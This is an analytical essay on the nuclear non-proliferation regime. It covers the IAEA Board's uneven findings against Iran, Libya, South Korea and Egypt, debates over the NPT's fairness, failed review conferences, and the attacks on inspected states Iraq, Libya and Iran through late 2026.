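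### Four reports to the Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, makes formal findings of non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether to make a finding. If it does, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council, although the statute sets no deadline for reporting it. Unlike the inspectors, who are international officials, the Board's members are governments with allies and rivals to consider.

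Between November 2003 and February 2005, the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, sent the Board reports on undeclared nuclear work in four countries. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, compared the outcomes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He judges that all four countries had broken their safeguards agreements and that the Board treated them inconsistently.

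| State | What it had not declared | Report to the Board | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge tests and experiments using some 830 kg of uranium compounds and metal | November 2003 | Finding in September 2005, report to the Security Council in February 2006 |
| Libya | A nuclear weapons programme | February 2004 | Finding in March 2004, report to the Security Council "for information purposes only" |
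| South Korea | Laboratory experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation | November 2004 | Chairman's summary, no finding |
| Egypt | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, some enriched fuel rods, and irradiation experiments | February 2005 | Chairman's summary, no finding |

The Board made its finding against Iran almost two years after ElBaradei's November 2003 report described years of concealment. On the day he issued the report, Iran told the agency that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had visited Tehran three weeks earlier, and Iran understood from them that they would not seek a referral to the Security Council that month if it kept its word. In the summer of 2004 Iran announced that it would resume some of the suspended work, but the Board waited more than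 another year to make its finding. Until then, Iran received the kind of leniency that South Korea and Egypt received permanently.

In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea itself told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had carried out secret experiments. The government said it had neither known of nor authorised them. The Board's chairman noted that the quantities were not significant, that Seoul was cooperating, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. Egypt's defenders could say that the amounts were small, that some of the work had been published in scientific journals, and that some of it was 15 to 40 years old. Inspectors found no sign of military involvement in either country.

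Goldschmidt accepts the point about the military but finds most of the rest weak. Some South Korean experiments went on for a long time, and Seoul's initial conduct could be read as an attempt to hide them. Uranium enrichment there had reached 77%, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), not far short of the roughly 90% typical of weapons. Egypt's irradiation experiments were recent, running from 1990 to 2003. And if publishing a paper counted as a declaration, any government could excuse a secret programme by publishing something about it. Goldschmidt also compares quantities, noting that Iran used only 1.6 kg of uranium gas to test its centrifuges. This helps his case less than he suggests, because a small amount of gas in a centrifuge is better evidence of a state's plans than a larger amount of uranium in storage.

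His best argument is the case of Libya, which admitted to working on a nuclear weapon. That was far worse than anything South Korea or Egypt had done, and the Board found Libya in non-compliance. But the Board also praised Libya's cooperation, the Security Council welcomed its change of course, and the United States lifted sanctions within weeks. A finding therefore need not lead to a penalty. The Board could have made the same finding about South Korea and Egypt, sent it to the Security Council for information, and taken no further action.

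Separating the Board's finding from its response settles most of the dispute. Iran's breaches were graver and it had hidden them systematically, so a harsher response to Iran was justified. But all four states had failed to declare nuclear material, and the Board is supposed to establish such failures. Its reasons for sparing South Korea were at least partly political. Seoul was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so a referral would have been embarrassing, and the Board had not yet made a finding about Iran's much worse violations. Global Issues also links ElBaradei's mild report to the European talks with Iran. This motive is harder to establish, since the technical reasons could also explain his caution.

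Iran used this confusion to argue that its referral to the Security Council had no legal basis, because inspectors had never used the term "non-compliance". Goldschmidt calls this wrong, and points out that the inspectors' report on Libya did not use the term either. Iran would probably have contested any finding, but the Board gave it a respectable argument to take to other governments, and could easily have avoided doing so.

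The Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) summarises the political scientist Reid Pauly's defence of the Board's discretion. Because most nuclear technology has civil uses, a government caught cheating can deny it and return to compliance without humiliation at home. A formal finding can take away that option. South Korea fits the argument well, since it cooperated fully and the agency later concluded that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. But the argument would justify the same restraint towards every government that might return to compliance, including Iran, and the Board creates a double standard if it applies the argument only to friends of its leading members.

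Goldschmidt proposed a rule to limit this discretion. The Board would treat any special report on a single country as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly stated otherwise. Critics might object that the agency's staff would then avoid special reports and bury breaches in their confidential annual review. Goldschmidt thought this risk very low, but a few months later his own research in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009) suggested it was higher. He describes how Egypt revealed further undeclared material after 2005 and how inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there in 2007 and 2008, neither of which the agency promptly reported to the Board. He saw no evidence that Egypt was hiding a weapons programme, and worried mainly about the agency's reluctance to report. His proposed rule would not help much if the staff could choose which findings to report to the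 Board.

States hostile to the West have sometimes benefited from the same caution. In 2008, after Syria refused inspectors access to several suspected sites, Goldschmidt wanted the Board to give it 30 days and then order a special inspection. The Board did neither, and it did not find Syria in non-compliance until 2011. Favouritism and reluctance to confront governments both explain some of the unevenness.

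### Staying outside the treaty

NPT members often receive the harshest treatment. Kaplow's 2015 paper uses statistical models to predict whether other governments punished states that were pursuing or had nuclear weapons between 1957 and 2001. With other factors held constant, the odds that a given government would threaten or impose sanctions were roughly four to eight times higher if the target belonged to the NPT.

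Legally this makes sense, because only a member breaks a promise by seeking the bomb. Other patterns in Kaplow's results look more like favouritism. Governments were less likely to sanction states that voted as they did at the UN. An alliance with a nuclear power also seemed to offer protection, but the effect was statistically clear in only two of the eight models. States that had joined many of the other agreements on nuclear security faced fewer sanctions too. Kaplow explains this as a judgment about intentions, since a government with a good record seems easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails. South Korea's lenient treatment in 2004 fits this explanation, and to that extent had a reason connected to the breach. The evidence is fairly thin, because governments threatened or imposed such sanctions against only 11 states.

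India is the clearest example of what a state can gain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, and exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group largely in response, to control trade in nuclear technology. In 2005, after India had openly tested weapons, President George W. Bush agreed to resume civil nuclear trade with it. In return, India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones and place the civil ones under safeguards. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against such trade, while leaving it free to continue making nuclear weapons.

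India had never signed the NPT, so the deal did not excuse a breach of the treaty. ElBaradei supported it because it put more reactors under inspection. But the suppliers exempted India alone from their rule, when they could have set conditions that any country outside the NPT might meet. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. Tannenwald reports that Pakistan then blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, saying that the waiver would widen India's lead in such material. The forum for the talks works by consensus, so Pakistan's objection was enough to block them. Pakistan had its own military reasons to oppose the proposed treaty, so the waiver may have been partly an excuse.

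Israel has never joined the treaty or confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Bell et al. (2023) list Israel, South Africa and Pakistan among the states that struck deals with Washington to keep their arsenals hidden. Scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that this policy persisted. When the United States failed to stop a friendly state from building a weapon, it pressed that state not to test or announce it. The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017) mostly admire this work, but one of them, Julia Macdonald, thinks Washington was less tough on valuable allies. She wonders whether it would have made fighter jet sales to Israel conditional on Israel signing the treaty if Israel had mattered less. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Sarkar, a reviewer in a related H-Diplo/ISSF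 forum, asks why Chinese and Indian tests alarmed Washington in a way that British, French and Israeli weapons never did.

Arab governments have sought concessions from the other parties in return for this exemption. When the parties met in 1995 to decide whether to make the treaty permanent, Arab states agreed to do so without a vote only after the conference called on every state in the Middle East to join. In 2010 the parties promised a conference in 2012 on ridding the region of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States announced that it would not take place on time, and Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013. Egypt's ambassador said that countries in the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

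North Korea joined the treaty, obtained the benefits of membership, and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after inspectors had caught it cheating. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has since punished it with many sanctions, but the treaty itself allows members to leave. Goldschmidt suggested that the Security Council decide in advance that leaving after a finding of non-compliance is a threat to peace, and that the departing state must surrender the equipment it received. Such a rule would treat future violators alike, because the Council would have adopted it before knowing whose ally the next violator would be. The rule would still depend on the permanent members to enforce it.

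### A cartel or a fair bargain

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers an explanation in which selectivity does not look like a defect. It combines two older views of the treaty, that it is a bargain most states accept willingly and that it is a cartel through which the nuclear powers keep others out. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the treaty has to be both. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than get the bomb and see their neighbours get it too, so they comply voluntarily. A few want the bomb regardless and have to be coerced, because otherwise their neighbours would feel exposed and start programmes of their own.

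Coercing a state is burdensome, so the superpowers can sustain it only if they have few states to coerce. Suppose, for illustration, that a superpower values a world with few nuclear powers at 40 and loses 5 for each state it coerces. It will coerce up to eight states, but not thirty. The two superpowers also have to cooperate, because each would otherwise be tempted to let its own friends arm while it policed the other's. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused within each bloc, as France did in NATO and China did with Moscow. They find evidence of the cooperation in the NPT negotiations and in how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out or cheated. They conclude that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

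If they are right, a critic who calls the treaty a device of the powerful is describing how it works. The great powers enforce the treaty, so they decide whom to enforce it against. Unfairness endangers the treaty only when it leads many more states to want the bomb, and the more immediate danger is that the great powers stop cooperating.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the article in Maddux's forum, doubts that unruly allies were the main cause. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States forced both sides to stabilise the Cold War, and that Moscow worried most about a nuclear West Germany. He also disagrees with scholars who see a steady American policy, arguing that wider strategy prevailed whenever it clashed with non-proliferation. The two accounts differ on motives, but in both the great powers choose when to enforce. Their choices look less like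 the management of a cartel, however, if they drop the treaty's aims whenever a more pressing need arises, as Washington did with Pakistan.

Tannenwald argues the opposite, that fairness holds the treaty together. Conservative critics say that governments seek the bomb for security and complain about injustice to cover this up. Tannenwald replies that many of the loudest complaints come from governments that are not seeking the bomb, such as Brazil's and Egypt's. These governments support the treaty but resist additions to it, including tougher inspections, limits on enrichment and stricter withdrawal rules. They are also reluctant to be as concerned about Iran and North Korea as the United States is.

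This is good evidence that the grievance is sincere, but weaker evidence that it drives policy. Diplomats have reason to present a commercial interest as a principle, and a country that wants to sell or enrich nuclear fuel would oppose limits on enrichment even under a fair treaty. South Korea is a close American ally that relies on American protection. In 2013 it was pressing Washington for the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and complained that Japan already had it. Both export ambitions and wounded pride gave it reason to make that demand, so it is hard to tell how much the grievance mattered.

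The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Coe and Vaynman's account requires most states to comply willingly, and fairness may help keep them willing. The accounts disagree about how much it matters. If states comply mainly because they fear their neighbours, they will tolerate a great deal of unfairness as long as somebody restrains those neighbours, but if they comply because they expect the nuclear powers to disarm eventually, they will tolerate it only for so long. The record of the treaty's conferences bears on both possibilities.

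### Three failed conferences

The parties meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to reach consensus in 2005, agreed on an action plan in 2010, and have not agreed on a final document since.

In 2015 the United States blocked the NPT review conference's final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a promise that Arab states had been trying to get fulfilled since 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops were occupying. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and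 Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

In two of the three years, a nuclear power blocked the text to protect itself or an ally. In 2026 an accused state held out against the nuclear power that had accused it and had just bombed it. Russia also had a paragraph on North Korea's weapons removed from the draft, which angered South Korea. The Soviet Union and the United States once had a common interest in restraining North Korea, but Russia is now willing to keep criticism of it out of a diplomatic text.

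The comparison with 1985 supports Coe and Vaynman. Israel had destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years before that conference, and nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The unfairness was as plain as it is in 2026, and the grounds for a quarrel were much the same. But the United States and the Soviet Union set their differences aside and worked for agreement, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) recalls, and they got it. Cooperation between the great powers is what has changed most since then. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute warned that a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China could lead many states that have forgone nuclear weapons to acquire them.

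According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together in 2026 to remove specific commitments to disarm from the draft, though they agreed on little else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the deleted passages included criticism of states that expand their arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's permanence does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. In Tannenwald's account, that principle is the justification for the treaty's unequal duties.

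The disarmament promise had already lost most of its content. Russia and the United States made deep cuts after the Cold War, which they cite as proof of good faith, but New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear powers are negotiating any. China is building up quickly, France has announced an expansion, and President Trump has threatened to resume testing. Kimball, who runs an American arms control group, judges that none of the NPT's five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting its obligations under Article VI. Nobody has the power to make that finding formally. The IAEA checks non-proliferation, but the nuclear powers have rejected every proposal for a similar body to check disarmament.

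Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s governments feared that there would be dozens within a generation, but a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states never arrived, as NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes. The treaty has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) describes decades of warnings that the treaty was about to collapse, during which most members complied with it. The treaty is not the only reason for this success, since many states never wanted the bomb and others had American protection. But double standards over India and Israel have been publicly known for decades without setting off a wave of withdrawals or new weapons programmes.

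The damage is instead that the parties can no longer agree on new measures. On the last day of the review conference, in May 2026, the United States tried to save the failed document's measures to strengthen the review process. Under the draft, the next conference would have held structured discussions of the nuclear powers' own reports on what they had done. Russia and China opposed separating these measures from the rest, as did Iran, according to Chatham House. The next review conference is in 2031.

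## Iraq, Libya and Iran: inspected states that were attacked

A government deciding whether to accept inspections must consider what will happen if it complies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not promise that other states won't attack an inspected country. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers gave the treaty's non-nuclear members assurances against nuclear attack, most of them with exceptions, but none of the five ruled out conventional bombing. In the simple model, this gap is relevant to *q*, the chance that a state is penalised despite complying. Iraq, Libya and Iran all admitted inspectors, and foreign forces later attacked all three. None had a record of full compliance, so none is a pure example of a compliant state that was penalised anyway.

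### Iraq: sanctions that disarmament could not end

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. In return, under paragraph 22, the embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest.

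UNSCOM inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 38,500 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and they demolished Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Iraq resisted for years and denied having made biological weapons until July 1995. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping complete records, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

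American officials undermined the offer in paragraph 22. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November Clinton said they would last "until the end of time, or as long as he lasts". The United States could act on these statements by vetoing any decision that Iraq had disarmed. If Saddam believed them, he expected sanctions whether he complied or not. Both *p* and *q* were then close to 1, so the gap between them, which is what deters, was close to zero.

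There was a case for keeping some pressure on Iraq regardless of its weapons. Saddam had invaded Kuwait and gassed Iraqi Kurds, and another paragraph of the same resolution tied the ban on sales to Iraq to the government's general conduct. But paragraph 22 set a specific condition for lifting the oil embargo, and Washington announced that it would not honour it. Iraq still made concessions several times when bombing seemed imminent, which suggests that the threat of force worked even after the offer of sanctions relief had lost its value.

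### Inspections as cover for spying

UNSCOM needed help from national intelligence agencies to find hidden weapons. The Iraqi units that moved weapons and documents before inspectors arrived were largely the same ones that guarded Saddam. From the mid-1990s, inspectors carried equipment to intercept those units' radio traffic, and governments helped decode it. The intercepts helped with disarmament, but they also provided information useful to anyone who wanted to kill or overthrow Saddam.

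In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used the inspections for their own purposes. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that American agents working as UNSCOM technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system, without its knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and most governments had treated the accusation as an excuse for obstruction. Iraq did use it as an excuse, but the accusation was also partly true.

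Iraq ended cooperation with UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, in October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security units that the inspectors had been trying to penetrate. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. These were sensible changes, but Iraq kept inspectors out for almost three more years.

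### The invasion of 2003

Inspectors returned in November 2002, as American and British troops gathered in the region. In under four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and supervised the destruction of some 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix complained that Iraq's cooperation was late and grudging, but he also cautioned the Council against assuming that Iraq still had the weapons it could not account for: "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." The invasion began on 20 March.

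The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had left doubt about his arsenal partly to deter Iran.

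Iraq was thus invaded over weapons it no longer had, after twelve years of behaving as if it still had them. This was a mistaken finding in the model's sense, though Iraq had encouraged the mistake and no international body had made it. The Security Council never authorised the invasion. The invading governments made their own finding and acted on it while the inspectors were asking for more time.

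Some argue that governments learned from the Iraq war to acquire nuclear weapons, because an unarmed Iraq fell and a nearly armed North Korea did not. Others argue that the war frightened governments into disarming, citing Libya's decision nine months later and a 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in autumn 2003. Both effects may have occurred, since the invasion could have raised other governments' estimates of both *p* and *q*. The dates don't show which effect was larger. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty two months before the invasion, and Libya had been seeking better relations with the West since the 1990s.

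### Libya, and what North Korea said it learned

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced nuclear and chemical weapons after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. During the talks, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In early 2004 the United States removed more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment. Libya crushed over 3,000 empty chemical bombs, joined the chemical weapons ban and began preparing to destroy its mustard gas. In return it got trade, diplomatic recognition and an end to most American sanctions, but no binding guarantee against attack.

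Seven years later Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with five members abstaining. France, Britain and the United States began bombing two days later, and NATO continued the campaign until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". After a nuclear test in January 2016, the state news agency again cited Saddam and Gaddafi as rulers who had lost power after losing their nuclear programmes. In 2018 the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. North Korea's angry response helped to put a planned summit on hold for a few days.

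The usual reply is that the intervention in Libya had nothing to do with weapons. Gaddafi had kept most of the bargain and had received what Britain and America promised. They turned against him because he was attacking his own citizens, and no disarmament deal had promised to protect him from the consequences. He was also not close to having a bomb, since much of the centrifuge equipment was still in its crates. Libya's new government found chemical shells that he had never declared, which is some evidence that he cheated.

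The reply is right that NATO did not intervene in Libya over weapons, but another ruler will care less about the motive than about whether a bomb would have stopped the intervention. Suppose a state that breaches an agreement has a 0.65 chance of being punished for it, and any state has an independent 0.30 chance of being attacked in some crisis. If weapons do nothing to prevent a crisis attack, the breaching state has about a 0.75 chance of being punished or attacked (1 − 0.35 × 0.70), compared with 0.30 for a compliant state, a gap of about 0.45. If weapons reliably prevent a crisis attack, the breaching state faces only the 0.65 chance of punishment, and the gap falls to 0.35. The gap would be smaller still if the bomb also deterred punishment for building it. An attack for unrelated reasons therefore weakens the case for compliance mainly among rulers who believe weapons would protect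 them.

North Korea's rulers clearly believe that disarming invites attack, but they cannot have learned this from the Libyan intervention, because they had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. At most, the intervention led them to demand more in return for giving the weapons up. Even that is uncertain, because a government that never intended to disarm would have found Libya just as useful as an argument. No government is known to have started a weapons programme because of what happened to Gaddafi. There is better evidence that American negotiators have since found it harder to offer assurances to states with nuclear weapons, because any promise of safety in return for disarmament prompts comparison with Libya.

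### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran is a more direct test of assurance because its agreement was detailed, inspectors confirmed its compliance, and another party left anyway. In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and give inspectors wider access. In return, the other governments would lift nuclear sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted.

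The deal also included a way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. A party that accused Iran of serious non-performance could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If it did not pass such a resolution, the old sanctions returned. The United States could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

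Iran had no comparable remedy against a party that broke its promises. The IAEA reported repeatedly from January 2016 that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, apart from two small excesses of heavy water that it corrected. On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. It waited a year, then began exceeding the deal's limits one after another in mid-2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

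Not everything Iran did after 2018 can be treated as a response to the American exit, because its obligations differed. Iran could argue that the deal's enrichment limits lapsed once the other side stopped providing sanctions relief, but its safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a separate duty that predates the deal by four decades. In 2019 the IAEA began asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran let inspectors into two of the disputed sites in 2020 but did not explain the traces to their satisfaction. In February 2021 it stopped following a rule that requires governments to report new nuclear plants when they decide to build them. In early 2023, according to Crisis Group, the IAEA reported that Iran had changed how its Fordow plant made highly enriched uranium without notifying the agency in advance.

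### The finding of June 2025 and the first strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, its first such finding against the country since 2005, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The resolution also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", according to FDD (2026), an American think tank hostile to Iran's government, which quotes the text at length. Western officials suspect that the traces of undeclared material come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies ever seeking a bomb.

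On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the visit never took place. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel said it was acting against an imminent danger, although in March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States and Iran had also scheduled another round of talks for 15 June.

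Israel attacked Iran one day after the Board found Iran in breach and asked it to remedy the breach, which leaves the Board open to the charge that its finding licensed the attack. Israel could not have planned an operation of that size overnight, but the finding gave the attackers a useful argument. If it affected the outcome at all, it did so by weakening political objections.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) recounts his reminder that the agency's members had declared such attacks on peaceful facilities a violation of the UN Charter and the agency's own statute. The agency could not enforce that principle. In 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel's destruction of an inspected reactor in Iraq, with the United States voting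 in favour. This time the United States was an attacker and could veto a similar resolution.

### How access collapsed

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety at the end of June 2025. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran justified the suspension by citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Over the next 14 months, diplomacy alternated with force.

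| Date | Inspections and diplomacy | Sanctions and force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections | UN sanctions return through snapback |
| November 2025 | Board demands an account of Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day | |
| February 2026 | Iran and the United States hold indirect talks in Geneva on the 17th and 26th | United States and Israel attack on the 28th |
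| June 2026 | Board backs a diplomatic solution; Iran and the United States sign a preliminary deal | By Iran's account, the United States resumes attacks about three weeks after the deal |
| September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | United States destroys five Iranian tankers; Iran hits American targets in Jordan |

Neither side has a good record of keeping its word in this period. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had done nothing to carry out the Cairo agreement before formally ending it. Yet PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that Iran let inspectors into nearly every undamaged facility at least once between the two wars. Grossi attended the Geneva talks in February to advise on verification, and the bombing resumed two days after the second round. A government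 could cite this sequence as clear evidence that cooperating and negotiating would not prevent an attack, although Iran was still withholding the access that mattered most.

Since then access has shrunk further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting. In its newest report, dated 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Al-Monitor, 2026), inspectors do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

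The more serious loss is knowledge of Iran's existing uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. According to Grossi, this would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and built weapons from it. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, or about 98%, but now cannot confirm the location, condition or amount of any of the stockpile. The strikes greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich more uranium by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be working. But detection, the first factor in the model, went from very good to very poor for the material closest to weapons grade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identifies an underground complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild.

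### Who is to blame for the missing uranium

Western governments argue that Iran was in breach long before anyone bombed it. Iran is the only non-nuclear member of the treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, and no civil programme of its size needs such a stockpile. It has refused to explain the traces since 2019. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, argues that the Board was, if anything, too patient. The Board put off its required report to the Security Council at five meetings while it waited for Iran to change course.

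The IAEA Board of Governors finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Council is unlikely to do anything because Russia and China have vetoes and joined Iran in denouncing the resolution. They also refuse to recognise the sanctions that returned through snapback. The United States, another permanent member, has bombed Iran without a Security Council resolution.

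Iran argues that the attackers created the situation for which the IAEA Board blames it. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Ambassador Najafi (2026) told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them while attacks and threats continued. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend a duty when performing it has become impossible or circumstances have changed fundamentally. He also said that the agency withdrew first and that it has never reported that even "one gram" of Iranian material was diverted to weapons.

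The legal argument is strongest for a bombed tunnel that might collapse or be bombed again, and weakest for a written report. Iran owes the agency an account of what happened to its uranium, and it can write one without admitting anyone to a dangerous site. The agency also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. The claim about diversion proves less than it seems to, because the Board's 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, and the Board added that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Inspectors have also worked at Bushehr in 2026, even though an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

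A stronger argument has little to do with treaty law. A truthful report would reveal where the uranium is, and two governments that have bombed Iran twice would want to know. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". On 31 October Trump said that one or two targets remained to be dealt with, including the site at Pickaxe Mountain. Washington has also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran responded by stressing that the agency must keep what it learns confidential, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). That worry is reasonable after UNSCOM. The attackers did not need inspectors to find Natanz and Fordow, which had been publicly known for years, but they might need them to locate 440.9 kg of uranium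 in portable containers.

Both arguments are largely correct. Iran broke its safeguards agreement for years, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, attacked sites that inspectors were visiting. The arguments conflict only over who deserves more blame. Assurance depends on whether Iran would have been safe if it had behaved better, and the evidence on that is mixed. Iran kept the 2015 deal for three years and nobody bombed its nuclear sites, though it lost the sanctions relief it had been promised. Israel and the United States attacked after it had built up a stockpile of highly enriched uranium with little civil use. A cautious government might conclude that an inspected state is safer if it keeps enrichment low. Iran's leaders can reply that they tried this and the United States walked away from the deal.

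### Whether Iran will leave, and who might follow

Calls in Tehran to leave the treaty have grown louder since the September vote. Legislators submitted a withdrawal bill that month, according to the state-run Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving, review defence strategy and build the necessary deterrent. According to Xinhua, its statement said repeated threats meant Iran could no longer place its hopes in the responsible international bodies. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026) quoted a senior legislator on 23 November as saying that several bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision.

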